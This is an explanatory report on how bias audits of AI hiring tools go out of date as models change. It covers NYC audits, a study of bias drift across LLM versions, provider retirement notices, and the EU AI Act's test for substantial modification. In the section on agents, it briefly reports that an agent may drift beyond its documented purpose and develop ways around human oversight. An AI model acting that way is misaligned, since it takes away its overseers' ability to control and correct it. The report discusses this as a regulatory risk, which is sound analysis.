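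Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always for an ethnic group or a combination of ethnicity and sex. This is compatible with the earlier finding in *Null Compliance* that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because that figure is a share of ratios rather than audits. The 13 distinct reports in *Null Compliance* contained 386 ratios, about thirty each, so the remaining 4% comes to roughly one low ratio per report.

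Many of the published audits say little about the tool that applicants faced. Some auditors who used test data had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues show how much this can matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom $s$ advanced, and the group membership of $x$ further applicants is unknown, then the group's true selection rate $r$ could lie anywhere in the range

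$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le r \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

Suppose the hiring tool's March audit covered 1,000 women, of whom 340 advanced, and 100 people whose sex was unknown. If all 100 were women, the women's rate could be anything from 30.9%, if none of them advanced, to 40%, if all of them did. If the men's rate stays at 40%, the ratio could be anything from 0.77 to 1.00. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and ethnicities as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

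The audits are even less useful for following a tool over time. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024. Some of the newer reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, which would renew the employer's permission to use the tool without adding evidence about its current version. Employers and auditors often overwrote the previous audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The reports also lacked version numbers, so Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a change in a ratio came from a change in the tool.

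New York's State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the agency's enforcement was "ineffective", with a poor process for complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, a firm that sells bias audits. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that the agency found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17. The agency had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx republished (2025).

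The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement will probably become stricter. The agency now has more money, more staff and a research division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, emphasises enforcing existing laws against AI companies. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should lead more employers to publish audits, but it would not fix the hiring tool's outdated ratio, because that employer is already complying.

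Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and another within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the compulsory impact assessments and relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. The 90-day rule therefore never took effect, and nobody knows how deployers would have interpreted "substantial" when a supplier changed their model.

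### One audit repeated over 13 months

The New York reports cannot show how quickly an audit goes out of date because they don't identify versions. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, studied the question by giving language models from five providers the same task three times over 13 months.

The prompt described the model as an experienced venture capitalist and presented a start-up with an AI tool for learning languages. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names signalled the founder's sex and one of six origins. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). This made 216 founder profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

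In September 2025, Facchini tested one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. A year later, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name through the same service. Facchini tested it again, along with newer models from the four providers and one from Anthropic. In October 2026, six models each judged the original pitch and five others, in fields such as logistics and health. The three rounds took 248,400 calls in total.

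The main measure is the extra money a model offered to founders from elite universities. Facchini reports this difference in euros and as an effect size, Cohen's $d$, which divides it by the standard deviation of the amounts. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered these founders €16,950 more on average. Its offers had a standard deviation of about €36,000, so $d$ was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

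| Comparison | Effect size | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 in 2025, and again in 2026 | 0.47, then 0.37 | €16,950, then €12,966 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both in 2026 | 0.37 and 0.34 | €12,966 and €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2026 | 0.42, then 0.41 | €32,141, then €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 in 2025, DeepSeek-V4 Pro in 2026 | 0.24, then 0.77 | €31,421, then €75,055 |
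| Mistral Large 2411 in 2025, Mistral Large 2512 in 2026 | 0.23, then 0.51 | €24,084, then €19,691 |

GPT-4.1's preference for elite founders shrank by about a fifth in a year. Its preference for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. The overall pattern across nine effects, covering sex, origin and university, also changed (joint test, $p$ = 0.005). When Facchini ran GPT-4.1 again five weeks later, the elite effect was 0.38 and had changed far less than over the preceding year.

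It is fairly safe to conclude that GPT-4.1's biases changed, but much less safe to say which ones did. The French and elite changes were statistically significant when Facchini treated every call as a separate observation. Neither was significant in a stricter analysis that used the 36 founder names as the sample and corrected for testing nine effects.

All four successors differed from their predecessors in their overall pattern, but on the elite preference alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after the strictest correction. In some of the other pairs, the gap in euros and the effect size moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was nearly twice GPT-4.1's, but its effect size was slightly smaller because its offers varied more. Mistral's gap shrank while its effect size more than doubled, because the newer model's offers varied much less. An auditor could honestly report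 either successor as more or less biased than its predecessor, depending on the measure.

DeepSeek's bias also took a different form. Among founders who received money, the elite gap fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who examined only those amounts would have reported an improvement, but the gap in the share of founders funded rose from 7 percentage points to 33. Since half of the profiles had elite universities, these figures imply that the old model funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, while the new one funded 91% and 57%. In New York's terms, the impact ratio for the other founders fell from 0.89 to 0.63, a larger drop than in the invented example of the hiring tool. GPT-4.1 funded every founder in both years, so its ratio stayed at 1.00, and a selection-rate audit would have missed both its bias and the change in it.

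The elite preference varied in size and form. It appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, which covered ten models, with effect sizes from 0.17 to 0.88. Across the six pitches, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The effect changed noticeably for two models in five weeks. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, it rose from 0.71 to 0.88 although the model's name stayed the same, and this change held up under the stricter analysis. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, so Facchini attributes the fall to instability. A single run of an unstable model gives a poor estimate of its bias, even on the day of the audit.

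### How much weight the study can bear

Facchini developed the theory, and the hypotheses about persistence and drift, after collecting the first two rounds of data. Only the prediction that the elite preference would appear across different pitches came before the data used to test it. The comparisons between years are therefore consistent with the theory but do not independently test it.

The software used in the first round also did not store which model had answered. Billing records roughly confirm the identity of three of the four original models. For GPT-4.1, on which the whole same-name comparison depends, the only evidence is the code that requested it. The prompt files from 2025 and 2026 are identical to the byte, so a change in wording can't explain the results.

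Nobody outside OpenAI knows why GPT-4.1's answers changed. The company may have altered its infrastructure or default settings, or substituted a different model. Facchini claims only that the same model name returned different results, which is what matters to an auditor. This is discouraging because Facchini had requested a dated version, the usual precaution against version drift. Still, each model had only one repeat run, so it is hard to tell how much of any change was ordinary variation. Three of the four successor comparisons also span a year, so the effect of replacing the model is hard to separate from the effect of time.

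A preference for elite universities is not in itself illegal discrimination, and an investor might defend it on economic grounds. Facchini chose to study it because it was large and common enough to track, and does not claim that it is unfair. The models also showed a preference based on sex, which is a legally protected characteristic. They favoured female founders in all 16 runs, with effect sizes from 0.07 to 0.54. Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring experiments likewise found small preferences for women. The effects of origin were much less stable. They rest on three names for each combination of sex and origin, and Facchini did not check how people perceive those names. The study therefore supports the claim that some biases persist across models, but gives no reason to expect that all biases do.

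### Who decides when the evidence expires

Facchini also examined what providers promise about changes by coding 43 passages from the public documents of the five providers and Together AI, the hosting service the study used to access DeepSeek's models.

| Company | Stated notice for standard models | What happened to the model tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Announced in October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would close in January 2027, three months later |
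| Google | None | Closed Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026 after three and a half months' notice |
| Mistral | Six months | Retired Mistral Large 2411 in May 2026 after three months' notice |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 remains available, with no retirement before September 2027 |

Providers have retired two of the four original models, a host has withdrawn the third, and the fourth has a shutdown date. The host's withdrawal of the DeepSeek model was the least final, because the model's weights are public and a company could have kept running it on its own computers.

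Every stated notice period is shorter than the year for which a New York audit counts. OpenAI and Mistral, the only companies whose promises Facchini could check against events, both gave half the notice they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not give a reason. The companies can also change the stated periods by editing the documents that contain them. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

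Some changes don't involve a retirement. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Facchini's runs, the elite effect was 0.41 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but the model's responses do not mention it. An employer that had audited a tool built on Gemini 3.7 Flash in September would have been relying on evidence about a different model within weeks.

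Facchini draws these findings together in a theory of evidence anchoring. According to the theory, an audit's useful life depends partly on whether the audited property is peculiar to one model or shared by a whole class of models, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. It also depends on whether the organisation that answers for the system controls changes to the model or a supplier does. An employer that runs its own copy of a model knows when an audit stops applying, because it makes the changes. If a supplier controls the model, the audit can expire without the employer's knowledge, although a class-wide bias will probably still be present in the replacement.

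The study tested only that last combination, a class-wide property in models that suppliers control. For this case, Facchini proposes either auditing the class, by testing the same property across many models and generations, or giving the accountable organisation more control, through stable versions, binding notice and a record in every response of which model produced it. A deprecation notice would then prompt a new audit, regardless of the audit schedule.

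Evidence about a class of models lasts longer than an audit of one model, but it predicts the direction of a bias better than its size. Results from ten models over 13 months give good reason to expect that next year's models will favour elite universities, so an employer that wants to avoid this should test for it without waiting for a complaint. The results give almost no indication of whether the impact ratio will be 0.89 or 0.63, which an applicant or a court would want to know. Facchini also tested the models with one short prompt, outside any hiring tool. A tool's instructions, notes and documents could strengthen or remove a model's own tendency. Developers can also train a preference away once they learn of it, so class-wide findings need occasional retesting too.

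### Which updates preserve the result

Many updates leave an audited ratio intact. Let $r_w$ and $r_m$ be the selection rates of women and men before an update. Suppose that the update newly advances a share $u_w$ of the women and newly rejects a share $d_w$, with $u_m$ and $d_m$ for the men. The women's rate becomes $r_w + u_w - d_w$, and the impact ratio stays exactly the same if

$$\frac{u_w - d_w}{r_w} = \frac{u_m - d_m}{r_m}.$$

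In words, both groups' selection rates must change by the same percentage. An update that alters no decisions, such as a move to faster computers, meets this condition. So does one that rescales every score without changing the order of applicants, if the employer always advances a fixed number from the top. If the employer uses a fixed cutoff score instead, rescaling can move more applicants above it in one group than in the other.

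An update can also preserve the ratio while reversing many individual decisions. If it newly rejects 50 women and newly advances 50 others, the women's selection rate is unchanged and the March audit is still correct. However, any explanations those 100 women received are out of date.

A provider doesn't need to know exactly which decisions changed in order to limit the damage. If an update changes at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the decisions in each group, then the new ratio is at least

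$$\frac{r_w - \varepsilon}{r_m + \varepsilon}.$$

For the hiring tool, with rates of 0.34 and 0.40, this stays above 0.8 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.1%. The provider could run the new version on 10,000 past applications, half of them from women, and compare its decisions with the old ones. If no more than 100 decisions differ, the ratio on those applications cannot have fallen below 0.8. Even if all 100 were women whom the new version rejects, the women's rate would fall only to 0.32. The provider would not need to know which applicants were women. If a tool started with a ratio of 0.95, about three times as many decisions could change before the ratio could fall below 0.8.

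The problem is harder if a company may change its model to evade an audit. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang proposed choosing test questions so that the auditor's estimate stays valid even if the company changes the model, provided the new model gives the same answers to those questions. This works well if the model must come from a limited family, because the answers rule out most of the other models in it. But Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing the questions does better than random sampling. Large language models come close to that condition. Reusing the March applications would therefore not be enough, and the auditor should include some applications that the provider could not have anticipated.

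In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), Ayoub Ajarra and Debabrota Basu consider ordinary updates as well as strategic ones. The updates may change the model in any way that leaves the audited property intact, and the paper examines how many labelled examples an auditor then needs to estimate that property. For statistical parity, which compares groups' selection rates, Ajarra and Basu prove bounds that hold for any mix of applicants. The number of examples depends on the "SP dimension", a measure of how varied the permitted updates are, so an auditor needs more data when the provider has more freedom to change its model. These results assume that an update preserves the property, so an employer can't use them to check whether a particular update did.

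Comparing decisions on the same applications is the most direct way to check that, but language models can give different answers to the same application on different days. If 3% of decisions change between two runs of an unchanged model, the 1.1% limit is useless, even though random changes mostly cancel out and leave the ratio about where it was. The provider must then calculate the ratio directly from a large enough sample, which requires the applicants' sex and ethnicity. Applicants often decline to give these details, and New York bans auditors from inferring them.

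## When EU law requires a changed system to be assessed again

When an update changes a hiring tool's impact ratio, the provider has to decide whether it may keep selling the tool under its old conformity assessment. The AI Act requires a new assessment only if the update is a substantial modification. Under New York's rule, by contrast, an audit counts for a year regardless of changes to the model.

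### The test step by step

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification. The definition amounts to three questions:

1. Did the system change after the provider put it on the market or into service?
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment?
3. If not, does the change affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

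The change is substantial if the answers are yes, no and yes.

The first question excludes changes outside the system. If a recruitment campaign brings in different applicants and the impact ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.73, the tool itself has not changed, so the provider needs no new assessment. The second question matters most in practice, because a change that the provider foresaw is not substantial even if it affects compliance. The provider may then be breaking some other rule, however.

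The test descends from EU product-safety law. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June paper from a Brussels think tank called the Centre on Regulation in Europe, traces it to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules. The guide is not binding, but national authorities rely on it heavily. Its 2022 edition treats a modified product as a new one if three conditions hold:

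- the modification alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer did not foresee this in the initial risk assessment;
- the nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased;
- somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

A parallel test covers software, and manufacturers may treat updates as maintenance if these do not affect compliance.

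The AI Act's definition is wider than the Blue Guide's because it covers any unforeseen change that affects compliance, even if the change creates no new hazard and doesn't increase risk. CERRE describes the definition as direction-neutral, and read literally, it could cover an update that raises the hiring tool's impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.90. The explanatory text in *Recital 128* goes further and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. If a provider changes the operating system and tests show no effect on compliance, the article doesn't require reassessment, but the recital seems to, because an effect was possible. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override an article, so the narrower reading is probably legally sounder, though a cautious provider might not want to rely on it.

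The Blue Guide's third condition is hard to apply to software that runs on the provider's own servers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that it is unclear whether anyone has made a product available again when a system already in use starts to behave differently. Article 43(4) of the AI Act largely removes this difficulty by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, whether the provider distributes the modified system further or the current deployer keeps using it.

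The Blue Guide says that when a modified product needs a new assessment, manufacturers do not have to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. If the provider of the hiring tool replaced its language model, it would have to repeat the tests of accuracy, robustness and bias, but it could probably keep much of its description of how recruiters oversee the tool.

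### Systems that continue to learn

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires that description to detail the changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at the initial assessment.

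A sentence such as "the model will improve with use" would therefore not be enough. The provider would have to describe what the tool learns from, how often it learns, and within what limits. Medical-device regulators already approve plans of this kind in advance. CERRE reads the exemption as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks.

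The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which clearly fits a tool that updates its weights from recruiters' clicks. The description fits less well if an engineer retrains the model every quarter, but the provider can then rely on the general definition, which exempts any planned change.

Agent memory is harder to classify. A hiring tool that saves notes on successful candidates adapts automatically, but its weights stay the same, and the recital refers to changes "to the algorithm and the performance". If saving notes counts as learning, the provider must describe the expected changes in detail to benefit from the exemption. Otherwise, the provider can argue under the general definition that it foresaw the notes because it built the memory. That argument requires less evidence, which is odd given that memory can change a system's behaviour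 within a few tasks.

Even when the exemption applies, Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. If graduates of two universities make up 20% of applicants but 40% of the candidates the hiring tool shows recruiters, about 40% of the successes in the next training set will come from those universities, even if the recruiters favour nobody. The provider could counter this by showing recruiters a random sample of lower-ranked applicants, or by giving the underrepresented cases more weight in training. Whether Article 15(4) applies to a tool that only saves notes depends on the same uncertain meaning of "learn".

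### Five changes to a hiring tool

The CERRE paper contains the most detailed public attempt to apply the test to ordinary updates. CERRE is a think tank whose members are regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among those that gave support or input to the series. Daniel Schnurr, the paper's author and a professor at the University of Regensburg, takes sole responsibility for its conclusions. The paper recommends keeping routine updates outside the regime, which would suit companies that update often. Its hypothetical cases are still useful, partly because it leaves so many of them unresolved.

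In the main case, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover them. Promotion is a separate high-risk use under the Act, and the new data and video feature could change the tool's performance and risk.

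Four variants each isolate a smaller change. The table shows whether each one meets the definition, first if the provider wrote a narrow initial assessment and then if it wrote a broad one.

| Change | Narrow first assessment | Broad first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | Purpose given as "entry-level retail roles": probably substantial | Purpose given as "ranking job applicants": probably not |
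| It retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications | No mention of retraining: substantial if compliance is affected | Retraining planned within stated limits: not substantial inside them |
| It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Only the default settings tested: substantial if compliance is affected | Whole range of settings tested: not substantial |
| The vendor installs a newer language model | One model named: probably substantial | Replacements allowed if they pass stated tests: arguable |

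Whether using the tool for more jobs changes its intended purpose depends on how specific that purpose has to be. The Act's definition includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. CERRE considers a move from one listed high-risk use to another to be presumably a substantial modification, but finds it ambiguous whether a wider use within the same category is one. Even a broad purpose would not fully protect the provider, because a new use could affect compliance without changing the stated purpose. For example, if the tool was developed with data from applicants for shop work, using it to rank pharmacists might breach the requirement for representative data.

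Retraining may shift performance between demographic groups. For example, it might lower the women's impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.82 in one year and to 0.78 the next. The AI Act sets no minimum ratio, so it is hard to say when the retraining has affected compliance. CERRE suggests that regulators could provide numerical thresholds where feasible, as long as these do not favour particular technologies.

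The retailer adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page. No code or training data changes, but different people reach the shortlist. The vendor must have foreseen that customers would use the page, but it may not have tested every setting. Suppose it tested the tool with experience counting for 20% to 40% of the score, but the page allows up to 90%. A setting of 80% is then foreseen in one sense, but the vendor has not examined it. The vendor could avoid the problem by limiting the page to the range it tested. Whether the change counts as a substantial modification also matters to the retailer, because a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25.

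Replacing the underlying model seems the clearest candidate for a new assessment. CERRE says the answer depends on whether the replacement falls within the changes anticipated at the start or within the learning exemption. The exemption seems a poor fit, because a vendor that installs a new model is not letting the old one adapt automatically. The vendor could still argue that it anticipated the replacement. It can reasonably foresee that it will change models, but it cannot test a model that does not yet exist or foresee how that model will behave. Facchini's comparison of DeepSeek models showed that a successor can be much more biased than its predecessor. The better reading is that a replacement counts as anticipated only if the vendor set out in advance the tests that any new model must pass, and the new model passes them.

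These rules are harder to apply to live testing, in which providers often send a random share of users to a new version and compare the results with the old one. If the vendor routes 5% of applications to a new model, it could call this research on the next version or deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such testing for high-risk systems, subject to requirements that include a testing plan, registration and informed consent. CERRE asks regulators to clarify how these rules apply to such comparisons, since the applicants in the 5% receive real decisions.

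### The hospital chain

CERRE's other main case concerns four AI systems from different vendors in one hospital, each of which has passed its own assessment. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and its doses are more cautious for patients whom A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward for deterioration, and its alarm is more sensitive for those high-risk patients. System D helps to allocate beds, partly based on C's warnings.

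The vendor of A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A pre-determined change plan covers the update, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores B and C now receive from A have a different meaning from the ones their vendors used to test them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A classifies a patient as high-risk if it predicts at least a 5% chance of death or major complications. C sounds an alarm when the probability of deterioration reaches 10% for high-risk patients and 30% for everyone else. Before the update, A gave an 80-year-old patient a score of 6%. It now gives the same patient 4%, which may well be a better estimate. That night, the patient's probability of deterioration rises to 20%. C does not sound an alarm, although it would have done so under the old score.

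Under the legal test, nothing in this chain counts as a substantial modification. The vendor of A made a change it had planned, and the vendors of B and C changed nothing. One could treat the four systems as one larger system assembled by the hospital, but the Act does not specify when such a combination counts as one system or who would have to assess it. CERRE leaves this question to future guidance.

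Article 72 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to monitor their systems in use and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The vendor of C should therefore notice that C's alarms have become less reliable. But to find the cause, it would need to learn about A's update, and CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies along such a chain should tell each other about modifications. The hospital, the only party that deals with all four vendors, could require each of them by contract to announce updates and could rerun a set of past cases through the whole chain before accepting an update.

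The same can happen in recruitment. If an employer uses one product to extract skills from CVs and another to rank applicants, an improvement to the extraction product can invalidate the tests of the ranking product.

### Three kinds of change in agents

Agents fit the test less easily, because much of their change happens between releases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes three mechanisms.

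Anticipated adaptation includes choosing a tool from a documented list, using information from earlier in the same session and retrieving documents. None of these changes the weights or the design. According to the paper, such behaviour is part of the system that passed the assessment if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.

A system learns after deployment when its weights are updated using user interactions or other data encountered in use. These updates may count as substantial modifications unless the provider planned and tested for them at the start.

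The hardest category is emergent drift, where an agent changes without a release date to mark the change. It may find uses for its tools that the provider never considered, combine them to do work outside its documented purpose, develop ways around human oversight, or build up a memory across sessions that gradually changes how it operates. The paper argues that the Blue Guide's test suits discrete software patches but fits continuous change poorly, and calls this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

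The boundary between the first and third categories is less clear than the paper's labels suggest. Retrieval is anticipated adaptation, while a persistent memory can produce emergent drift, but the hiring tool uses retrieval to read its memory. On its first day it has few notes to retrieve, but after six months most of them might be favourable notes about graduates of the same two universities. The mechanism is still the one the provider documented, and only the contents of the memory have changed. A provider that had assessed the mechanism with an empty memory could truthfully say that it foresaw retrieval, but an authority could learn little from those tests about how the tool ranks candidates now.

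The paper proposes treating the agent's running state as part of its versioned design. The provider would save dated copies of the tool list, the memory and the rules in force, compare behaviour with the assessed baseline, and use a written procedure to decide when a deviation meets the definition in Article 3(23). Without these copies, the provider could not tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs.

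### Whether untraceable drift bars an agent from sale

*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that providers cannot lawfully place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market, and calls this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". The timing was wrong even when the paper appeared in April 2026, because the requirements it relies on were not due to apply until August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Other laws, such as the GDPR, already apply to many agents, but the paper's argument does not rely on them.

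Once the requirements apply, a provider will have to show that its system meets the rules on human oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging, and evaluate whether it continues to meet them. A provider cannot honestly declare conformity if it can neither show that the system stays within the assessed behaviour nor detect when the system departs from it.

The weak point is the word "untraceable", because a provider can detect a change without tracing its cause. A provider that gives its hiring agent the same 2,000 test applications every week may discover that the rankings have shifted without knowing why. It could then suspend the agent or restore an earlier memory, which may be enough to keep the system compliant. It could also prevent much of the drift by clearing the memory regularly or restricting the agent's tools. One of the paper's footnotes is stricter, saying that providers can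 comply only with infrastructure that assigns every proposed action a level of oversight and records the responsible person's decision. A different footnote, which is closer to the Act, acknowledges that human intervention before a decision is not always required and depends on what is appropriate and proportionate.

Drift is also not untraceable by nature. Shao and colleagues could trace their customer-service agent's collapse in safety because they had kept its logs.

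Despite these objections, from December 2027 a provider should at least not declare conformity for a high-risk agent if it has no way to find out whether the agent still meets the requirements. For a hiring agent, though, the provider makes that judgement itself, so an authority would have to discover the problem afterwards.

### When an updated system is still the same system

Under Recital 128, a substantially modified system should count as a new one. This assumes that people can tell when a system is no longer the same. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats this as a philosophical question with practical consequences.

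The paper's main example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. Twelve institutions in the country have bought licences for it. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. The provider also adds constraints to reduce age-related disparities, and a new type of explanation. The hospital's engineers make other changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many of the doctors think it is a different system that needs a full reassessment.

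Ferrario's criterion compares three things at two times. $F$ is the function for which the designers built the system. $P$ is its "trustworthiness profile", the set of requirements that define proper working in its context, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. $L$ is the level at which the system meets them overall. The system persists from $t_1$ to $t_2$ if

$$F(t_1)=F(t_2), \quad P(t_1)=P(t_2), \quad L(t_1)=L(t_2).$$

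The emergency system keeps its function, but the new fairness constraints and explanations change its profile. By this criterion, it is now a different system unless the provider determined those changes in advance.

Ferrario matches the first two parts of the criterion to two concepts in the AI Act, a system's intended purpose and the requirements for high-risk systems. The third part has no precise counterpart, because the Act refers to levels of accuracy and trustworthiness but doesn't combine them into a measure. The Act also gives only a sufficient condition for a system to count as new, whereas the philosophical criterion is meant to settle every case.

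The criterion shows providers what they would have to write down before anyone could judge whether a changed system is still the same, but it would make a poor legal test. Measured performance almost never stays exactly equal, so a test that required $L$ to do so would count the system as new every week. A single overall level can also hide a trade-off. If the hiring tool has an accuracy of 0.90 and an impact ratio of 0.80, their average is 0.85. After an update that raises accuracy to 0.95 and lowers the ratio to 0.75, the average is still 0.85, but the women who apply are worse off. A usable test would need a separate tolerance for each requirement.

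Ferrario also asks when two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. The Act has no criterion of its own for systems that are not part of a regulated product, such as hiring tools. This gap matters whenever somebody wants to apply evidence about one copy to another. Suppose forty employers buy the hiring tool in March. By September each copy has its own notes and documents, and one employer discovers that its copy ranks women lower. The authority must decide whether to order a correction for that employer or for all forty. The provider's single declaration of conformity covers every copy, although no two now behave alike.

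### Whether the Act already provides for change

A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, but the requirements apply for as long as the system is in use. Risk management under Article 9 must be continuous, with regular reviews, and the duties of logging and post-market monitoring also continue. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the hiring tool's memory comes to favour two universities so heavily that the tool breaches the requirements, the provider must act even though nobody has made a substantial modification.

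There is also a good reason to keep the threshold for reassessment fairly high. CERRE warns that a very broad reading would discourage providers from improving their systems. A vendor should correct a bias as soon as it discovers it, but it may hesitate if the correction requires a new assessment. The direction-neutral wording adds to this problem because it does not clearly separate repairs from other changes.

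This defence depends heavily on the word "foresee", which is undefined. A provider might foresee only that it will replace its language model some day, or it might describe the kinds of model it would accept, or specify the tests a replacement must pass. Article 3(23) does not distinguish between these cases. Recital 128 requires the provider to have assessed the changes in advance, but only in its passage on systems that learn.

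Providers therefore have an incentive to write broad first assessments. CERRE calls the breadth of the assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who will bear the burden of reassessment later. For hiring tools, the same company writes the assessment, approves it and then decides whether an update falls inside it. But the provider must support a broader claim with suitable data and tests. A company that defines its tool's purpose as ranking applicants for any job should have evidence about accountants and bus drivers as well as shop assistants. While most of the technical standards are missing, however, the company can largely decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

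Small changes raise a similar problem. If each monthly update lowers the hiring tool's impact ratio by 0.01, the ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.79 in six months, though no single update looks important. Article 3(23) refers to "a change", which suggests judging updates one at a time, but it also uses the initial assessment as the point of reference. CERRE proposes that regulators consider a backstop in which providers periodically reassess whether their minor updates together amount to a substantial modification. This would place some burden on CERRE's own member companies, which makes the proposal more credible. An authority could get much of the same benefit by interpreting the existing definition as requiring comparison with the version originally assessed.

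### The position in December 2026

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 without clarifying the test. Regulation 2026/1744 changed the timetable but left Article 3(23) and Article 43(4) as they were.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring |
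| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Other systems on the market before the duties begin will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amending regulation applies this exemption to a system's "type and model". If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of the hiring tool in November 2027, it can sell more copies in 2028 without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same.

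Whether the high-risk rules apply to these older systems depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That equivalence is hard to apply because older systems never had an initial conformity assessment in which the provider could have foreseen later changes. A new language model would probably count as a significant change in design, but a growing collection of saved notes probably would not. A tool with a memory could therefore change a great deal in use and still keep its exemption.

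Standards offer little help so far. The quality-management standard came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament. The published standard is relevant because the Act requires providers to have procedures for handling modifications. But providers also need to know what counts as adequate accuracy, robustness or logging to decide whether an update has affected compliance, and the standards on those subjects are not finished.

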